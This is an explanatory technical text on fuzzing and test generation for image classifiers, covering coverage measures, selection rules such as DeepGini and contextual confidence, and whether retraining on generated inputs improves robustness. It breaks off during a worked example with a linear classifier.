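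DeepXplore increases this objective by gradient ascent on the pixels and stops when the networks' predictions differ. Before each step, it modifies the gradient so that the image changes only in a permitted way. One rule allows changes in lighting, another allows changes inside a single rectangle, and a third adds small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. The lighting rule moves every pixel by the same amount, in the direction given by the gradient's mean. With gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, the mean is positive, so all three pixels become brighter, whereas FGSM would darken the second one.

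The tests covered 15 networks for digits, photographs, driving, PDF malware and Android malware. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement. Finding one took about a second on average on a laptop.

Differential testing misses any error that all the networks share, and it works poorly on networks that are nearly the same. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier with variants trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It took 616 steps when they differed by 100 images, and it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when they differed by one image.

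They also retrained three digit classifiers for five epochs after adding 100 generated images to the 60,000 MNIST training images. They labeled the generated images by majority vote among the networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial images. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because the paper reports ordinary test accuracy of 98.3% to 99.0% for these networks, which leaves less than two points to gain. The experiment also did not measure resistance to an attacker.

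### Neuron coverage

The last term in DeepXplore's objective raises neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Testers of ordinary software similarly measure the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, but this is not very informative for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same code. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs executed every line of code but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

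A small example shows the calculation. A network receives two values, x₁ and x₂, and has four hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₄ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

| Neuron | Input A: (0.9, 0.2) | Input B: (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.1 |
| h₃ | 0.1 | 0 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0, each input activates two of the four neurons, so its coverage is 50%. Together the two inputs activate all four, so the pair's coverage is 100%. With a threshold of 0.25, only h₁ and h₄ count as activated, and the pair's coverage falls to 50%.

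Two inputs are hardly a thorough test, and the same problem occurs in real networks. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST images can activate nearly every neuron of a digit classifier. But a coverage figure means little without its threshold. When Pei and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.75, even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in their networks.

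Neuron coverage is meant to make the generated tests more varied. In one DeepXplore run on MNIST, adding the coverage term raised the average distance between generated images and their seeds, measured as a sum of pixel changes, from 238 to 283. The number of disagreements between the tested models fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues accept that drop because a generator can inflate its error count with tiny variations on one failing image.

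### The fuzzing loop

DeepXplore follows gradients, but many test generators use random mutations. They adapt coverage-guided fuzzing, a method that has found many serious bugs in ordinary software. A coverage-guided fuzzer randomly changes a program's inputs and keeps the changed inputs that cause the program to run new code, because further changes to them may reach more of the program.

Odena and Goodfellow brought the method to neural networks with TensorFuzz, and Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a second fuzzer with more kinds of mutation. Both follow roughly this loop:

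1. Choose a seed from a pool of inputs.
2. Mutate it at random.
3. Check that the change stays within the permitted limits.
4. Run the network, and save the input as a failed test if the oracle finds an error.
5. Measure coverage, and return the input to the pool if it reaches something new. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat until the time runs out.

TensorFuzz favours recent additions to the pool. An input added one unit of time later than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen. DeepHunter works with batches of images and favours the batches it has mutated least often. It doesn't mutate failed tests further.

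For images, TensorFuzz adds random noise, optionally with an ℓ∞ limit on the total change from the original seed. It measures coverage by comparing each new input's activations, often only the logits, with those recorded so far. The input counts as new coverage if its activations are more than a set distance from the nearest recorded ones.

In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier in 32-bit arithmetic and then made a 16-bit copy of it. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz changed pixels by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found inputs that the two versions classified differently for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. The test needs no labels because it treats the 32-bit version's output as the correct answer.

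TensorFuzz was also tested on a classifier with a numerical fault deliberately planted in its loss. It found an input that produced an invalid number in each of ten runs, whereas random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradient attacks are poorly suited to finding such faults because no obvious loss measures how close an output is to being an invalid number.

DeepHunter uses eight image transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). Repeated movements soon make an image unrecognisable, so DeepHunter allows only one of them per image. It allows repeated changes to pixel values if the result meets one of two conditions:

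- Fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, by any amount.
- No pixel has changed by as much as β × 255 levels.

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, a 784-pixel MNIST image passes if at most 15 pixels have changed, by any amount, or if every change is smaller than 51 levels. If the image has been rotated or moved, DeepHunter measures these changes against the rotated or moved version, because the image's pixels no longer line up with those of the seed.

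### Finer coverage measures and surprise

Neuron coverage can stop increasing before a test generator has found a network's errors. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepHunter stopped gaining neuron coverage after 24 batches. It then kept applying single mutations to the same images, and it found no errors in 24 hours. When guided by other coverage measures, it found between 6,100 and 7,900 errors on the same network.

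These measures come from DeepGauge, a 2018 paper by Ma and colleagues. DeepGauge first records the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data. *k*-multisection coverage divides that range into *k* equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts how many of the two regions outside the range, one below and one above, the tests reach. Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training, *k* is 5, and three tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 11. The tests reach two of the five sections and one of the two outer regions. Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would have counted this neuron as covered after the first test.

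Other measures count the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Xie and colleagues added a counterpart for the least active neurons.

Across seven networks, fuzzing raised average *k*-multisection coverage from 28.8% to 75.8% and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 10.8%, but neuron coverage only from 28.3% to 33.9%. Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage produced 19,500 failing inputs, compared with 54,200 for the measure based on the least active neurons. These totals do not show how guided fuzzing compares with unguided mutation, and they may include many variations on the same failure.

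Kim and colleagues introduced surprise adequacy, which scores an input by how much the network's internal activations for it differ from those for the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions. One uses kernel density estimation to estimate how likely the input's activations are, given the training activations, and the other uses the Euclidean distance between the input's activations and the training activations.

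In the small network above, input A produces the activations (0.7, 0, 0.1, 0). If the closest training input produced (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0), the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. To turn surprise into a coverage measure, a tester divides the range of scores into intervals and counts how many contain the score of at least one test input.

Fuzzing can also be much faster with a surprise measure than with a coverage measure. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) reports average fuzzing times of 148 minutes with a density-based surprise measure and more than two days with *k*-multisection coverage. But a meaningless image can be as surprising as a rare and useful one, so a high surprise score does not guarantee that an input is a good test.

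### Realistic transformations and solvers

Some generators imitate conditions that might affect a camera's images. DeepTest, a 2017 program by Tian and colleagues for testing self-driving software, blurs, shears and otherwise transforms road images, guided by neuron coverage. According to Odena and Goodfellow, it relies on metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as expected instead of checking for a single correct answer. For example, a steering network should output nearly the same angle for a road image and a slightly blurred copy.

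Fog and rain change most of an image and can exceed any small norm budget, so Vekariya and colleagues drop norm limits for such transformations. The seed's label then remains valid only if the fog is thin enough for a person to see through.

Symbolic methods express the search as a set of equations and inequalities. DeepConcolic, by Sun and colleagues, uses concolic testing, which alternates between running the network on a concrete input and using a solver to find a new input on which the network behaves differently in a chosen respect.

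A toy network from Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, shows what a solver can do. It has two inputs, a and b, and four hidden neurons. Near the point (0.5, 0.5), all four neurons are active, and the scores for the two classes simplify to

- class 1: −2a − 8b
- class 2: 4a − 17b

At (0.5, 0.5) the scores are −5 for class 1 and −6.5 for class 2, so the network predicts class 1. Class 2 wins when 4a − 17b > −2a − 8b, which simplifies to a > 1.5b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount δ satisfies this when δ > 0.1. At (0.61, 0.39), for example, the scores are −4.34 and −4.19, so the network predicts class 2. FGSM with ε = 0.11 would find the same point, but the inequality also proves that no change of less than 0.1 per input can succeed, which a failed attack could not prove.

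Each neuron can be on or off, so n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own equations. Khan and colleagues note that solvers therefore do not scale to large networks. Their method splits the problem by first looking for small changes to the weights in a middle layer that would cause an error. It then works back to the first layer and finds a change to the input that has the same effect as the changed weights.

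### Search inside a generative model

A generative model can turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic image. Changing the latent vector changes features such as the slant of a digit, while random changes to single pixels mostly add noise. Sinvad, a test generator, adds a random value to one entry of the vector at a time and keeps changes that make an error more likely or raise surprise coverage. A related tool, Feature Perturbations, alters the outputs of the generative model's first layers.

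*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) uses a generative model, CycleGAN, to mutate images during fuzzing. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate images from one style to another and back. The returned image differs slightly from the original, and this difference serves as the mutation. Because the pair learns only from images, it doesn't depend on the network under test. CAGFuzz then extracts features from both images with a separate classifier, VGG-19, and accepts the new image if the cosine between the two lists of features is above 0.9.

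DeepJanus describes each handwritten digit as a set of curves. It moves the curves' control points and redraws the digit, so the result still consists of pen-like strokes. This method requires a good way to describe the type of input, and Riccio and Tonella could not find one for ImageNet photographs.

### Comparison with FGSM and PGD

FGSM and PGD are also generators of failing inputs, and the table sets them beside the other methods.

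| Generator | What it maximises | How far it may move | What it needs from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Loss on the correct label | ε per pixel, in one step | Gradients |
| PGD | Loss on the correct label | Anywhere within ε, in many steps | Gradients |
| DeepXplore | Disagreement and neuron coverage | Lighting changes, rectangles or patches, with no norm limit | Gradients and activations of several networks |
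| TensorFuzz | Distance from earlier activations | Random noise, with an optional ℓ∞ limit | Activations of chosen layers |
| DeepHunter | A chosen coverage measure | One movement, plus limited changes to pixel values | Activations of all neurons |
| Solvers | Nothing, or closeness to the seed | Any limit written as an equation or inequality | All weights |
| Sinvad | Probability of an error, or surprise coverage | Whatever the generative model can draw | Output probabilities, and activations for surprise |

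Within a small norm budget, PGD has a large advantage over a fuzzer because it uses the gradient to choose how to change every pixel at once. A fuzzer mutates inputs at random and only afterwards checks whether the change was useful. But PGD searches for high loss around one image, and its objective does not require its results to differ from one another. In the comparison by Pei and colleagues, DeepXplore's inputs activated 33.2% more neurons on average than the same number of adversarial inputs.

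### Unrecognisable and mislabelled images

Riccio and Tonella measured how often generated images become unrecognisable or lose the seed's label. They define an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image can still be mislabelled, for example if the generator turns a clear 5 into a clear 6.

The study ran five generators until each had produced 100 images that a classifier got wrong for MNIST, 100 for SVHN, and 20 for ImageNet. Every MNIST and SVHN seed was a 5, and every ImageNet seed was a pizza. Two of 220 crowd workers judged each image, and the study discarded images if the two disagreed about validity. DLFuzz, which appears only in this comparison, adds faint noise to raise both neuron coverage and the chance of an error. The study used a version of DeepXplore that attacked a single network. In each cell, the first figure is the share of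 images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | not tested |

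Most images were recognisable, but many no longer matched their original label. Of Sinvad's valid SVHN images, 91% no longer showed a 5. A developer who added them to the training set as 5s would be training the network on mostly false labels. The search encourages this because a generator looking for images that the classifier does not label as a 5 can succeed by producing an image that is not a 5. In those cases, the classifier may have been right.

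The exact percentages may not carry over to other classes, since each task had only one seed label. The ImageNet figures are the least reliable. The two judges agreed on only half of Sinvad's 20 images, so its 60% is six of ten images.

Automatic filters can remove some invalid images. Dola and colleagues showed that generators which alter pixels produce such images, and that these can distort coverage scores. Their filter, DAIV, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The network reconstructs images like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. DAIV sets its cut-off by comparing ordinary images with a second, unrelated set, such as CIFAR-10 pictures for a house-number task. SelfOracle, a similar filter, needs no second set because its user determines the cut-off by choosing what share of ordinary images it may wrongly reject.

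On average, the two filters agreed with the human judges on 78% of images, but in some cases they completely failed to tell valid images from invalid ones. The judges agreed with one another on 93 of DeepXplore's MNIST images, finding 75 valid and 18 invalid. DAIV accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected 65 of the valid ones, probably because DeepXplore had lightened the black background that every MNIST digit has. On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including the four from Sinvad that the judges had rejected.

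Neither filter checks whether a generated image still matches its seed's label. Both accepted all of Sinvad's SVHN images, because a generated 1 looks like an ordinary house number even when its seed was a 5. Riccio and Tonella found the changed labels only by asking people which digit they saw.

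## Selecting generated inputs and retraining on them

A fuzzer can produce thousands of failing inputs within minutes, many of them small variations on the same image. To improve the network with them, a developer has to choose which to keep, check their labels and train on them. Further training on the inputs it got wrong is the usual way to repair a network because, unlike ordinary software, it has no single faulty line of code to edit.

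### The retraining loop

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, describe a testing program that alternates between generating tests and retraining until the network meets a set standard. With added checks for unrecognisable and mislabelled images, the loop is:

```
given: trained network f, training data D, seeds S taken from D,
       separate validation data V, required accuracy r, number of tests n

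repeat until f reaches accuracy r on V, or time runs out:
    T ← inputs generated from S on which f fails
    remove unrecognisable images and near-duplicates from T
    check the label of each remaining input
    A ← n inputs chosen from T by a selection rule
    D ← D together with A
    f ← f trained further on D
    stop if accuracy on unaltered images has fallen too far
```

Adding too many generated inputs lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) mention two common limits in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*. The first is to add at most a tenth as many tests as there are training images, and the second is to lose at most one percentage point of clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10, a tenth is 5,000 tests, so a mini-batch of 128 images contains about 12 generated ones, whereas in PGD training all 128 are adversarial.

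The developer can fine-tune the existing network or train a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning takes less compute than a full training run. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 additional epochs, or 40 on CIFAR-10. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 40 epochs at the final learning rate from ordinary training. Training from scratch can also make the generated tests less useful, because inputs that caused errors with the old weights may not cause errors with the new ones.

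The loop generates new tests against the current network in every round, but most experiments with these methods generated tests once and retrained the network once. PGD training, by contrast, generates new examples at every update.

### Why the same tests cannot serve twice

After fixing a bug in ordinary software, a programmer reruns the test that failed. A pass is good evidence that the bug is gone, because a proper fix changes the logic behind the error and so also corrects the program's behavior on other inputs that trigger the same bug.

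Retraining gives the network each failing input with its correct label, and a large network can memorise these pairs. A network retrained on 1,000 tests could therefore pass all of them without handling any new input better. Wang, Wei and colleagues call this "a false sense of robustness" and recommend measuring accuracy on a separate set of altered inputs before and after retraining.

The safest way to keep the validation data separate from the training data is to divide the seeds before generating anything, so that no photograph has variants in both. Suppose the training data include a photograph of a truck with artificial fog. A network that has memorised the truck may recognise it in a slightly foggier version of the same photograph, even though that version is technically a new input. A foggy photograph of a different truck better tests whether the network has learned to cope with fog.

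### DeepGini

The simplest selection score needs only the network's output probabilities. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each input the score

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

where p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes. With two classes, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) give 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible score. The probabilities (0.9, 0.1) give 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. DeepGini ranks inputs from the highest score to the lowest, on the assumption that the network is most likely to be wrong where it is least certain.

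This is useful when a developer has many unlabelled inputs and can label only a few. It makes less sense once every input in the pool is a known failure. Suppose the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51 on one test and 0.9 on another. DeepGini scores the first test 0.50 and the second 0.18, so it ranks the first higher, even though the first has a loss of 0.71 and the second 2.30. In experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, DeepGini often chose tests with a lower loss than those their own rules chose.

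### First-order loss

Ranking tests by their loss has a different drawback. Some seeds are easy to push to a high loss and others are not, so a ranking by loss would favour tests from a few easy seeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore ask how close each test is to the worst one available around its own seed. Their score, first-order loss, is

FOL = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where x is the seed, x′ is the test, g is the gradient of the loss at x′, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The angle brackets stand for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

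The score uses the same tangent approximation as FGSM to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the budget. With g = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A test that has moved from its seed by (0.1, −0.1) has a second term of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so its score is 0. By this estimate, no permitted change would raise the loss further. A test that has moved by (0.05, −0.1) scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, because its first value could still rise by 0.05.

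A low score therefore indicates a strong adversarial example, at least locally. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD examples had much lower scores than FGSM examples.

For tests with an ℓ2 budget, Wang, Chen and colleagues use ε times the Euclidean length of g and leave out the second term. A test at the edge of the permitted region can be up to 2ε from the opposite edge, but their derivation assumes that every permitted point is within ε of the test. The shortened formula also leaves out how far the test has already moved, so it measures only how steep the loss is at the test. In the example above, a test at the worst point under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 should score 0, but the formula gives 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

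The study compares two ways of choosing tests by this score:

- KM-ST divides the range of scores into equal sections and picks the same number of tests at random from each.
- BE-ST takes half of the tests from the highest scores and half from the lowest.

If scores range from 0 to 1 and KM-ST divides that range into four sections to choose 400 tests, it picks 100 with scores below 0.25, 100 between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. Both rules deliberately mix strong and weak examples.

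### Contextual confidence

Wang, Wei and colleagues score a misclassified test input by its contextual confidence, which is the average probability that the network gives to the same wrong class on slightly altered copies of the input.

Suppose a test has three such copies, and the network assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70 to the wrong class on them. The contextual confidence is the average of these, 0.57. A second test can have exactly the same output probabilities as the first, and therefore the same DeepGini score, but a contextual confidence of 0.82 because its copies fool the network more consistently. In the experiments, the researchers averaged over 20 copies of each test.

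A high-scoring test is meant to represent a whole neighbourhood of errors, so training on it should correct more of them than training on an isolated failure. The selection rule takes the highest-scoring test from each seed, then the second-highest from each, and so on until it has enough. This prevents variants of a single easily altered image from filling the training set.

### RobOT's experiments

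Wang, Chen and colleagues tested their method on four image classifiers. The table shows the FGSM step size (for pixel values from 0 to 1) and clean accuracy before and after retraining on a selected tenth of the FGSM and PGD examples.

| Dataset | Network | FGSM step | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.3 | 99.02% | 98.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 0.03 | 90.70% | 90.63% |
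| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 0.03 | 88.84% | 87.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 0.01 | 90.39% | 90.13% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other datasets. These losses are much smaller than the 8 to 13 points that Mądry and colleagues lost on CIFAR-10, but the attacks were also weaker. A step of 0.01 is about 2.6 of the 255 intensity levels, while the usual budget is eight. The smaller budget probably does not fully explain the smaller losses, since Tsipras and colleagues lost 2.6 points with adversarial training at only two levels. Another possible reason is that retraining leaves most of the training images unaltered.

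The researchers measured robustness with 20,000 adversarial examples per dataset, half from FGSM and half from PGD. They define robustness by attacks on the network under evaluation, but they describe a single set of examples for each dataset.

In the first comparison, they built one large pool of tests with FGSM and PGD together, and one each with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT. ADAPT is a coverage-guided generator that changes which neurons it tries to activate as it runs. From each pool, they selected between 1% and 10% of the tests with KM-ST, BE-ST or DeepGini and retrained the network on them. Robustness rose steadily as they added more tests. KM-ST and BE-ST did better than DeepGini in all but one case, and their gains were on average 30% to 85% larger, depending on the pool.

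Retraining on FGSM and PGD examples often improved robustness more than retraining on tests from the three coverage-guided generators, at least on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. This was partly to be expected, since FGSM and PGD also supplied the validation examples. Training on one source of altered inputs gave only limited protection against others. Networks retrained on attack examples did worse on tests from the coverage-guided generators, and on CIFAR-10 their average accuracy was 19% on DeepXplore's tests, 14% on DLFuzz's and 18% on ADAPT's.

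### Twenty minutes of fuzzing

RobOT also includes a fuzzer. It follows gradients to raise the probabilities of wrong classes and the first-order loss together, and it keeps a changed input if its first-order loss is a new high or is almost zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran this fuzzer and ADAPT for the same length of time and retrained a network on the tests from each. After 20 minutes, the results were:

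| Dataset | RobOT: tests | RobOT: gain in robust accuracy | ADAPT: tests | ADAPT: gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7,226 | 68.02 points | 8,943 | 54.38 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 69.03 points | 21,872 | 27.24 points |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 39.99 points | 33,692 | 34.51 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 27.36 points | 6,947 | 20.54 points |
| Average | 13,667 | 51.10 points | 17,864 | 34.17 points |

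RobOT produced fewer tests but improved robustness more on every dataset. Its average lead of 17 points depends heavily on Fashion-MNIST, where it was ahead by 42. On the other three datasets, its lead averages about nine points.

Wang, Chen and colleagues say the difference arises because ADAPT makes many tests around one seed to raise coverage, and not all of those tests are useful for training. The results fit this explanation, but the two programs differ in both search method and objective, so the comparison does not isolate the value of first-order loss.

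### Random selection as a baseline

Beating DeepGini is only impressive if DeepGini is better than picking tests at random. Wang, Wei and colleagues checked this for each of the selection rules. They used four networks, trained on Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each network they had three pools of tests, from FGSM and PGD, ADAPT, and RobOT, and they selected between 1,000 and 20,000 tests at a time. This gave 84 comparisons with random selection:

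| Selection rule | Comparisons in which it beat random selection, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0 |
| BE-ST | 12 |
| KM-ST | 39 |
| Contextual confidence | 84 |

KM-ST therefore did about as well as random selection. The average difference on each network was between −1.2 and +0.5 points and was not statistically significant. DeepGini does worse than random selection on pools made up of failures, so RobOT's advantage over DeepGini does not show that RobOT chooses inputs well. A later study that extended RobOT had also noticed that random selection sometimes came close to KM-ST.

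Selection by contextual confidence beat random selection by an average of 3.2 to 7.4 points, depending on the network. With 10,000 tests from the FGSM and PGD pool, for example, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 62.5 points, compared with 51.7 for random selection.

The rule also spreads its choices over many seeds, so its benefit might not come from the score. A second experiment separated the two effects by dividing the FGSM and PGD pool into five bands of contextual confidence and applying the same rule within each. The results suggest that the score does identify useful tests. With 6,000 tests, selecting from the highest band instead of the lowest increased the gain in robust accuracy by 8 points on Fashion-MNIST, 21 on SVHN, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

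### CLOVER's gains

CLOVER, the fuzzer that Wang, Wei and colleagues built around this score, reuses successful changes. Suppose it has found a change that makes the network classify one image of a cat as a dog. When it works on another cat image that the network also classifies as a dog, it adds that change to the current test input, follows the gradient for a few steps and keeps the result if the contextual confidence has risen.

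The researchers gave CLOVER, RobOT and ADAPT 18,000 training images as seeds. They ran each program for 30 minutes to five hours, then retrained the networks on 1,000 to 6,000 of the tests it generated. They measured robustness on 20,000 FGSM and PGD examples made from separate test images. CLOVER had the largest gain in all 64 combinations of network, time and number of tests. Its average gain was 55.0 points, compared with 32.2 for RobOT and 28.3 for ADAPT. The next table shows the gains with 6,000 tests after five hours of fuzzing.

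| Dataset and network | ADAPT | RobOT | CLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 60.59 points | 71.68 points | 83.83 points |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 31.34 points | 36.11 points | 50.07 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 50.72 points | 48.21 points | 81.22 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 24.38 points | 31.59 points | 62.98 points |

RobOT's lead over ADAPT is much smaller here than in its own paper, and on CIFAR-10 it has disappeared.

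Two modified versions of CLOVER help to explain its advantage. Removing the changes borrowed from other seeds reduced the average gain over five-hour runs from 55.9 to 51.3 points. Making CLOVER prefer low contextual confidence instead of high reduced the gain to 34.7 points, so the choice of tests mattered more than the borrowing.

It may also have helped CLOVER that its tests resemble the validation examples. CLOVER uses the same loss gradient as FGSM and takes repeated steps as PGD does, while ADAPT uses neuron activations to guide its search. CLOVER could also change a pixel value by up to 0.05, or about 13 levels, while the ten PGD steps used for validation on CIFAR-10 can change it by only about four levels in total.

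A gain of 81.22 points means that the retrained CIFAR-10 network classified at least 81% of the validation examples correctly. This network, a small ResNet-20 trained with a few thousand extra images, is still not more robust than the best network on RobustBench, which has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. It scored higher because the examples in this test were weaker and the researchers had generated them against the network before retraining.

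Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried the three programs on a CIFAR-10 network with published adversarially trained weights. RobOT and ADAPT found no failing tests in five hours. Running them for 24 hours and doubling the permitted change made no difference. CLOVER found more than 5,000 failing tests in five hours. A developer who used only RobOT or ADAPT might have concluded that the network had no errors.

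### FuzzInsight and the origin of the seeds

In 2026, Vekariya and colleagues published a larger retraining experiment that used realistic changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. They combined seven coverage measures with three ways of choosing seeds and tested them on four datasets, including GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each coverage measure, they retrained a network on the failures found with that measure and tested it on failures found with other measures.

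| Dataset | Accuracy on held-out failures before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% |
| Average | 2.82% | 80.36% |

The starting figures are near zero because the fuzzer kept only images that the original network misclassified. Any change to the weights would probably correct some of them, so the rise of 77.5 points overstates the benefit of adding failures to the training data. Training a second copy of the network for the same time on ordinary images would show how large the overstatement is.

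The choice of coverage measure made little difference to accuracy after retraining, so Vekariya and colleagues recommend the measures that need the least computation. Latent space class dispersion was the fastest, with an average fuzzing time of 128 minutes. It is the average distance between the network's internal features for an input and the centre of its class.

The results are also doubtful because the seeds came from the test set. The seeds were all the test images that the original network classified correctly, 7,400 for CIFAR-100. The researchers therefore retrained the network on altered copies of the same images they then used to measure clean accuracy. A network that has trained on a foggy copy of a photograph has an advantage on the original, though the researchers describe the test set as an independent benchmark because the unaltered images were not in the training data. Wang,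 Wei and colleagues declined to retrain on tests made from test images because of this advantage.

On average, clean accuracy changed by about 0.4 points, and on CIFAR-100 it rose by more than three points. The original network already classified every seed correctly, so memorising the seeds cannot directly explain the rise on CIFAR-100, which must have come from other test images. But training on copies of the seeds would help the network keep classifying them correctly, which could hide a loss of accuracy on new photographs.

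The same problem affects the held-out failures. Vekariya and colleagues split the failures into training and held-out sets by coverage measure, not by seed, and those for all seven measures came from the same images and the same kinds of change. A foggy traffic sign in the training data could therefore have a nearly identical counterpart among the held-out images. The 80.36% shows that the network learned to recognise these photographs under such changes, but it probably overstates accuracy on photographs that were never seeds.

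### Narrow seed selection

The three ways of choosing seeds differed much more than the coverage measures did. TensorFuzz's rule, which favours recent additions to the pool, found failures from only 7% of the available seeds on average. DeepHunter's rule, which favours inputs it has mutated less often, found failures from 65%. A new rule, Equalized Sampling, reached 78% by limiting how often the fuzzer may mutate the descendants of any one seed (100 times by default).

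Networks retrained on TensorFuzz's narrow selection lost 21 points of clean accuracy on average, and 43 on CIFAR-100. With Equalized Sampling, the average change was close to zero. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the held-out failures rose by 84 points with Equalized Sampling, 77 with DeepHunter's rule and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that repeated variations on a few images lead to overfitting.

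That explanation is plausible, but using test images as seeds exaggerates the contrast. A broad selection puts copies of most test images into the training data, while TensorFuzz's selection on CIFAR-100 included copies of only about a tenth of the seeds. Part of the apparent benefit of variety may come from training on more of the test set. Repeating the experiment with seeds from the training images would separate the two effects.

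### Searching during training

SENSEI, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2020, moves the search for new inputs into training. For each training image, it looks for the variant with the highest loss under the current weights and trains on it. The variants combine ordinary image changes, such as rotation, shifting and altered brightness. SENSEI searches for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best.

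For example, a network might have a loss of 0.3 on an image rotated by 10 degrees and 0.9 on a brightened copy. SENSEI would choose the brightened copy and generate further variants from it. By the next epoch, the network may have learned to handle brightness, and the search can then move on to a different change, which a stored set of tests cannot do.

SENSEI therefore resembles adversarial training more closely than RobOT or CLOVER does. Both SENSEI and PGD training look for a high-loss version of each image and repeat the search as the weights change. But SENSEI searches among visible changes that keep the object recognisable, while PGD makes small independent changes to every pixel. SENSEI's search needs only the network's loss on each candidate, not a gradient with respect to the input. It can also save time by skipping images whose variants the network already handles well.

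## Whether retraining on generated inputs protects against attacks

Most retraining experiments generate their tests once, against the original network. An attacker can compute new perturbations using the retrained weights, so accuracy on the old tests is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

### Passing the old test and failing a new one

A linear classifier with two inputs can show the problem. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a bias, and predicts "positive" if the sum is above 0. The point (1, 1) is positive, and the attacker may change each value by up to ε = 0.5.

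With weights (2, −1) and a bias of −0.5, the score at (1, 1) is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction is correct. The attacker lowers the first value to 0.5 and raises the second to 1.5. The score is then 1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the prediction is wrong.

Suppose the developer adds (0.5, 1.5) to the training data with its correct label, and retraining gives the weights (−1, 2) with the same bias. The table compares these weights with a third set that also has the same bias.

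| Weights | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (0.5, 1.5) | Score at (1.5, 0.5) | Lowest score the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), original | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| (−1, 2), retrained | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

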